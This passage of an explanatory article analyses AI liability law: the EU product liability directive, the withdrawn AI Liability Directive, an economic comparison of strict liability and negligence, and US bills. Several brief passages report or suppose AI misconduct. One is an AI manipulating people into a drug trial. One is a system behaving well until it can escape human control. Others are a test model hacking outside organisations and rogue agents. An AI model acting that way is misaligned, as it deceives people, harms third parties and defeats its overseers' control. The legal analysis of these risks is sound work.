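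The court also looks at when the product left the manufacturer's control, which for software may be years after the sale. A later, better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Recital 30 would let a court find a product defective because another from the same production series has already been proven defective. Copies of a software version are usually identical, so one user's victory could make the next user's case much easier.

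### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 10, the injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in two ways.

The first change gives claimants access to the company's evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing, and can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. The company can also request evidence from the claimant. Broad disclosure is routine in American litigation, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the national laws, describes the change as significant for European countries where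 courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

The second is a set of rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that the court takes as proved unless the company disproves them.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
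| An obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The second presumption can apply when a product lacks any required safety feature, including an activity log where the law requires one. The third covers obvious malfunctions, such as a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and few AI errors will be that obvious.

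The last presumption matters most for AI. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and the injured person need not explain how the system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. She must still show that a defect or a causal link is "likely". The recital contrasts this with the high degree of probability that many national courts demand, so the presumption should help more in those countries than where courts already accept anything more likely than not.

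A claim could still fail despite the presumptions. In the earlier chatbot example, the safer design prevented only one dangerous answer in four. A court might presume causation because the harm was typical of the defect, but the company could then use the replay results to show that the dangerous answer would probably have come anyway. The presumptions help an injured person most when nobody can produce figures like these.

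### The company's defences

A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Villasenor expected makers of learning systems to use this defence. Article 11 removes it when the manufacturer still controls the software and the defect is due to that software or to a missing safety update. A manufacturer that can supply updates has control, so the makers of most apps and online AI services have lost this defence. A developer that publishes a model for download and can no longer update the copies may still have it.

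Under the directive, a company is liable if someone is hurt by a product that is defective because it lacks a necessary update the company could have supplied. The directive does not itself require companies to issue updates. If the company supplied the update and the user neglected to install it, the court can reduce or refuse compensation.

The development-risk defence protects a company that proves no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Under Recital 52, the relevant period is the whole time the product is within the manufacturer's control. On that reading, a company could lose the defence if researchers publish a way to find the flaw while the company still controls the product, even years after launch.

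AI developers shouldn't be able to rely on the development-risk defence just by arguing, as they will be tempted to, that nobody can explain why a model behaves as it does. Testers can discover that a model gives dangerous answers without knowing why. The defence is stronger when nobody had seen that kind of failure before or had any way to find it. In that case, the defence conflicts with recital 32, which would hold companies responsible for unexpected behaviour, but the defence is in an article, and an article prevails over a recital.

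Member states may keep existing rules that exclude this defence, but any new exclusion must be proportionate, serve the public interest and cover only specific categories of product. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries whose laws or bills retain the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland has never had it and plans to continue without it.

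A company can also avoid liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, or if it never put the product on the market. The injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

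### A claim from start to finish

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an app that calculates her insulin doses with a machine-learning model. The developer launched the app in February 2027. In March 2028 the developer installs an update overnight, and the next evening the app recommends nine units for a meal for which it used to recommend six. She injects the nine units, passes out from low blood sugar, falls and breaks her wrist.

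She has her medical records and the app's history of doses, which should make the claim plausible. She doesn't have the old version of the app, because the update replaced it. The court orders the company to hand over its test results for both versions and any similar complaints. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.

Suppose the company complies, but the files contain thousands of pages that her lawyer can't interpret. The duty covers evidence the company already has, and recital 42 extends it only to documents compiled from that evidence, so it is less clear whether the court could make the company run new tests on the old version. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft law expressly allows courts to order such compilations, while Finland's lets them decide only how existing evidence is presented.

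A recommendation of 60 units would look like an obvious malfunction, but nine is less clearly wrong, so she relies on the presumption for excessively difficult cases. Her expert compares the company's results for the two versions and finds that the new one recommends much higher doses after certain meals, with no medical reason for the change. Two other users have reported fainting. This evidence should be enough to show that a defect is likely, even though nobody has explained what changed inside the model.

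Low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin, so the court can presume causation as well. The company may still rebut this presumption. If the log shows that she entered 90 grams of carbohydrate when she had eaten 60, the app may have calculated the dose correctly from a wrong number. The dispute would then be about whether a safe app should have flagged the entry.

If the company can't rebut the presumptions, its defences are weak. It can't rely on the app's safety in February 2027, because it controlled the update. The development-risk defence fails too, since comparing the two versions would have revealed the problem. She recovers her medical costs, her lost wages and the price of the watch she broke when she fell, as well as compensation for pain if national law allows it. She can't recover the price of the app.

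The liability is strict in the sense that she never had to show what the engineers did wrong, and evidence of careful testing would not by itself have cleared the company. But if both versions had recommended nine units, and doctors agreed that nine was reasonable, she would have lost because there was no defect, even though following the app's advice injured her.

### Which countries are ready

Reed Smith reports that by late summer 2026 three countries had completed their laws (Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July) and twelve others had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed and applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria will be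 late, as its government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Delay matters because an injured person generally can't use a directive directly against a private company. Until her country writes the directive into national law, she depends on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The finished laws may also differ from country to country. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this.

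The old rules still govern products already on the market, which include most of today's chatbots. But under recital 40, a substantial modification through an update or continued learning counts as a new release. A major upgrade in 2027 could therefore bring an older chatbot under the new law.

### The AI Liability Directive and the fight to revive it

The European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, on 28 September 2022 for claims that depend on fault. The injured person would still have had to prove that a developer or deployer had been careless, but a court could then have presumed that the carelessness led to the AI system's output. Judges could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems, the EU AI Act's category for uses such as hiring. The directive would have helped in some cases that product liability doesn't cover, such as a claim against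 an employer that carelessly used a biased screening program.

The proposal had opponents in Parliament as well as among governments. In May 2025 the internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to reject it, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Commission had announced in February that it would withdraw the text, and formally withdrew it in October. Fault-based claims therefore remain under national law, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes.

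The dispute returned in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Her comparison is a better argument for the 2024 directive than for reviving the withdrawn one, because the 2024 directive already puts AI systems and phone chargers under the same rules.

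Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, has a stronger argument. He points out that fines under the act punish companies without compensating victims, and that people still struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system acts autonomously. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) also reports the opposing view of Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member. Kokalari said that European developers are losing ground to American and Chinese rivals, and that the Greens and Socialists must live on a "different planet" if they want more rules. She considers the AI Act a full rulebook already. Her concern about competitiveness is reasonable, but a rulebook enforced by fines doesn't solve the compensation problem Benifei describes.

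Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave Parliament a more practical explanation, saying that the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the product directive already address some of the same issues.

The division partly crosses party lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative, joined Benifei in 2025 in asking the Commission to bring back an updated version of the AI liability directive (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said that members from several parties see gaps in the protection of European businesses as well as individuals (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). A company, for example, has no claim of its own under the 2024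 directive if a defective AI agent damages its servers.

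## Should AI developers pay even when they took reasonable care?

Villasenor's case for making careful developers pay is based on fairness. Economists instead ask which liability rule leads developers to take worthwhile precautions and run only worthwhile services.

### The three rules on one set of numbers

Suppose an AI service would earn its developer $5m before safety costs. Without precautions, it would cause $10m of harm to other people on average (the expected harm). Precaution A costs $2m and cuts the expected harm to $4m. Courts can easily check whether the developer took it because it is a standard set of tests. Adding precaution B costs another $1m and cuts the expected harm to $1m, but courts can't tell whether the developer took it. For example, engineers might spend months investigating odd results that no standard test covers.

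Society does best with both precautions, which leave a gain of $1m ($5m of earnings minus $3m of safety costs and $1m of harm). Precaution A alone leaves a loss of $1m.

Under negligence, a developer that skips precaution A pays for the harm, so it takes A. It then owes nothing for the remaining $4m of harm. Precaution B would cost it $1m and save it nothing, so it does not take B, and society is $1m worse off than if it had.

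If the developer must pay even without fault or a defect, as under liability for abnormally dangerous activities, precaution B costs it $1m and saves it $3m in damages. The developer therefore takes both precautions, whether or not the court knows about B.

Under strict product liability, the developer takes B if injured people can prove that a service without B is defective, perhaps by replaying conversations as in the earlier chatbot example. Otherwise, the developer stops at A, as under negligence.

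The rules also affect whether the service runs. Suppose it earns only $3.5m. Even with both precautions, it costs society more than it earns, so it should close. The table shows society's gain or loss in each case, assuming that a service with both precautions is not defective. The last column includes an extra $2m in benefits that go to people who pay the developer nothing.

| Rule | Precautions taken if it runs | Earns $5m | Earns $3.5m | Earns $3.5m, and others gain $2m |
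|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A | −$1m | −$2.5m | −$0.5m |
| Strict product liability, defect not provable | A | −$1m | −$2.5m | −$0.5m |
| Strict product liability, defect provable | A and B | +$1m | −$0.5m | +$1.5m |
| Liability without fault or defect | A and B | +$1m | $0 (closes) | $0 (closes) |

Courts deciding negligence cases rarely ask whether an activity was worth doing. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. If a developer runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, and someone then gets around its safeguards to run a huge scam, the developer will probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

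The AI researcher John Wentworth, in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, sees a similar problem in medicine. Doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves in court, while hospitals neglect handwashing, which protects patients. He would make hospitals liable for any harm that happens under their watch. He points to workers' compensation, which made American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Employers then added safety devices to their machines, and accident rates fell. That is encouraging, but workers' compensation pays fixed amounts for injuries that are easy to recognise, and AI harms are seldom as easy to recognise or put a price on.

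### What strictness might cost

The last column of the table shows the main economic objection to strict liability. When others gain $2m, the service with both precautions is worth $1.5m to society, but a developer that must pay for all the harm shuts it down. Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the liability. This holds only for benefits the developer can charge for. Negligence also falls short, because it keeps the service open without precaution B, at a loss of $0.5m. Strict product liability does best here if the defect is provable, because the developer takes precaution B but doesn't pay for the last $1m of harm. That advantage depends on others gaining enough from the service, since closing it would be right if they gained only $0.3m.

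In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell questioned more broadly whether widely sold products need product liability. They argued that manufacturers already have reasons to make these products safe, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators set standards. They added that many injured people have insurance and that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate them. In the example, if each dollar of compensation costs another dollar in legal fees, the $1m gain under liability without fault or defect disappears. Their argument is stronger for a chatbot with millions of customers than for an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, because customers have little reason to avoid a product that harms only strangers, and AI regulation is still thin.

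Others worry that liability discourages innovation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, show why the effect can go either way. In their model, a firm's effort to develop a new technology equals

(b<sub>N</sub> − b<sub>O</sub>) + (r<sub>O</sub> − r<sub>N</sub>)H

where b is the expected profit from the new (N) or old (O) technology, r is the probability that it injures someone, and H is what an injury costs the firm in liability. If the new technology is safer than the old one, the second bracket is positive, and a higher H encourages the firm to develop it. If it is riskier, a higher H discourages the firm.

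Evidence from outside AI counts against the simple claim that liability stops innovation, and suggests that the amount of liability matters a great deal. Among large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, firms with higher expected liability costs spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. When states capped some of the damages that doctors could owe, patenting of medical devices fell by 15% on average, apparently because doctors had less need of devices that reduce risk.

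### When the developer can't pay

All these results assume that the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing $1bn in harm, and a $0.5m precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1m, so the precaution is worth taking. But if the developer has only $100m in assets, it can lose at most $100m. Its expected loss is 0.1% of that, or $0.1m, so it skips the precaution.

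Neither strict liability nor negligence can make a company pay more than it has. A company with $100m can pay only $100m of a $1bn judgment, even if everyone agrees that it was careless to skip the precaution.

Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, shows how insolvency can affect claimants. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The lawsuits probably weren't the main cause, since the company's losses could have bankrupted it without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company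 spent $10m a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3m a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8m to $9m a month.

Claimants are still in a weak position. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50m and describes Disney's $20m as the opening bid in an auction. If the $20m were all the money available and every creditor ranked equally, each would get less than 40 cents on the dollar. CBS News describes the Disney deal as a non-exclusive licence, so the company may raise more by selling the business itself to someone else. But a bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and lenders with collateral are paid before injured people. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't explain what will happen to the lawsuits.

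State attorneys general also intervened with a notice on 14 October, reserving the right to object to a sale that doesn't address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That may protect future users, but it doesn't increase the money available to people the app has already harmed.

When the company that caused the harm can't pay, claimants look for another that can. Galasso and Luo give the example of Vitek, a maker of jaw implants that went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants, and although it won every case, the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40m. Other suppliers left the market, patenting of implants dropped, and in 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants.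 Cloud companies and developers of foundation models could end up in DuPont's position if the AI start-ups they supply go bankrupt.

### Insurance and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance is one reply to the insolvency problem. If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $1bn, an insurer would charge at least $1m without the precaution and very little with it. Spending $0.5m on safety would then save money. But the insurer must be able to check that the developer took the precaution, which is difficult if the precaution resembles B. Unlike a court, an insurer can at least inspect a company before anything goes wrong and refuse to cover it. Insurers also need to estimate how much harm a system could cause, and Weil concedes that this will require better methods for testing models.

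Some risks are too large for any one insurer. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks liability alone gives companies a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. He suggests that pooled insurance like the nuclear industry's may be a long-term solution. A pool can compensate victims, but if every member pays the same premium, none saves money by being safer. The law behind the nuclear scheme also caps what plant operators owe. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate people, not to prevent catastrophes.

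Weil prefers punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't recruit enough people honestly, manipulates them into taking part. If some of them suffer severe side effects and sue, ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add a sum for the catastrophe that a more capable system might have caused through the same kind of deceit, so that the company pays for that larger risk while it can still afford to.

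Suppose ten such near misses occur for every catastrophe, and the precaution prevents both. Without it, the developer with $100m faces a 1% chance of a near miss. If a court would take the whole $100m each time, the developer's expected payment for near misses is $1m, so the $0.5m precaution is worth buying. With only two near misses per catastrophe, that expected payment falls to $0.2m. Adding $0.1m for the catastrophe brings the total to $0.3m, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it again.

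Weil accepts that his proposal fails if warnings are rare, and says lawmakers might then need to require approval before release, as they do for drugs. But the most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings because, as Weil notes, a system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Courts would also have to put a figure on a disaster that never happened.

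Wentworth opposes punitive damages because they can force a company to stop selling a risky product even when its benefits exceed the harm it does, much as a ban would. A company that pays only for the harm can keep selling it. He makes a possible exception where few victims bring claims, and Weil's case looks similar, since nobody could collect after a large enough catastrophe. Wentworth's objection is still a good one wherever a court overestimates the risk.

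### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

Courts could adopt the strictest rule without new legislation by treating advanced AI like blasting or keeping a tiger. American law reserves this rule for uncommon activities that create large risks even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks building powerful systems that nobody fully understands qualifies. He argues that because AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, a developer can follow every known best practice and still leave a serious danger.

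In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* (2026), Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, reaches the same conclusion by looking at cybersecurity. He notes that AI companies describe their own models as increasingly good at breaking into computer systems and their own guardrails as imperfect. He infers that some risk to digital infrastructure remains however careful the developer is. Blasting is subject to strict liability for the same reason. Under strict liability, courts would no longer have to decipher the latest research to decide what reasonable care was.

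Porcaro admits that courts might reject the argument. They have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten injury or property damage, while most cyberattacks cause financial loss or expose data. He thinks courts might extend the rule, particularly to attacks with physical effects, such as a hospital losing power, and that state legislatures could also extend it.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities also depends on how uncommon the activity is. Huge numbers of people use chatbots, so using one can hardly qualify, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. The rule is therefore easier to apply to training and testing those models than to their everyday use. It also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, so a developer could be strictly liable when its model attacks a bank but not when the model gives someone a bad diet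 plan.

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that a model it was testing had broken into the systems of several outside organisations. Strict product liability fits such a case badly because section 402A applies to sellers, and the harm came from a test, not a product someone had bought. The organisations can sue for negligence, but they would have to show what careful testing required. If courts treated the testing itself as abnormally dangerous, the organisations would not have to show this, though they would still have to meet the physical-harm requirement. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over attacks by its agents (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

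In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao (2026) proposes a narrower rule that applies strict product liability when an AI agent changes its own goals or takes a new course without checking with the user. He would use the log of exchanges between the agent and the user to find where the agent departed from its instructions. The rule would suit a case in which a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm, but it would not help the victim of a user who asked for the harmful result.

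### Open models and large companies

Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that strict liability might also reduce the supply of open models, which anyone can download and modify. An open model resembles the $3.5m service with $2m of outside benefits, because its developer earns little or nothing from most of the people who use it. The developer also can't monitor those users or withdraw the copies they have downloaded. That makes liability harder to bear, but it also makes the harm harder to stop, so a blanket exemption would leave victims of the riskiest open models with no one to sue except users who may have no money. The European directive's exemption for non-commercial software is a reasonable compromise.

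Kahn adds that strict liability might lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for a medical start-up's mistakes may decide to offer the medical service itself, where it can control how people use the model. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect, since a large company can cover its own losses while a small one must find an insurer. But a small company that can't pay for the harm it causes in effect makes its victims subsidise it.

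Dickinson prefers general tort law to new legislation partly because the largest companies have the resources to shape new laws. But general tort law already includes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, so his argument bears more on who should make the rule than on how strict it should be.

Strict liability may also drive developers abroad if only one country adopts it. Weil notes that developers would still be liable for harm they cause in that country, but victims may be unable to collect if the developer has no assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

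### What American lawmakers propose

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. It would cover financial and reputational losses as well as physical and psychological harm, which makes it much broader than the European directive.

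The bill combines negligence with strict liability. A claimant could win by proving careless design, careless warnings or a broken promise about the product. She could also win by proving that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer used "all possible care". For a design claim, she would have to identify a reasonable alternative design unless the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill ties this requirement to the carelessness claim, so it is unclear whether it also applies to the strict liability claim. If it does, the strict liability claim will often add little. A separate provision, much like the malfunction doctrine, would let courts infer a defect from the kind of accident.

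If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would have to pay in its place. This gives victims another source of compensation and deployers a reason to avoid developers that can't pay damages. But a small business that did nothing wrong could end up paying for a defect it had no means of finding.

The bill would probably not close the gap that OpenAI's test exposed. Courts would judge both defects and alternative designs as of "the time of sale or distribution", and a model still in testing may not have been sold or distributed. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026.

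The rogue-agent incidents led to new proposals in the autumn. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley called AI agents "a product" and said their makers should be responsible for the damage the agents do, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His planned bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal hacking laws to both. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known and serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Victims would be worse off if claims under the bill replaced existing ones. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to adopt strict liability instead.

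On 1 October, Roll Call reported that Hawley had not yet introduced his bill. Later that day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it.

Senators were also discussing a duty of care for AI developers in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask companies to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty resembles negligence, but an official would enforce it before anyone is hurt. It could therefore help prevent harms too large for any company to pay for, although it would not by itself compensate victims.

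Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill is right to worry about third parties, since they never agreed to the risk and can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product.

Some opponents of regulation now support liability as a substitute. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wants companies to pay for the damage they cause but denies that this can replace regulation. The insolvency example supports him, because a company that can't pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.
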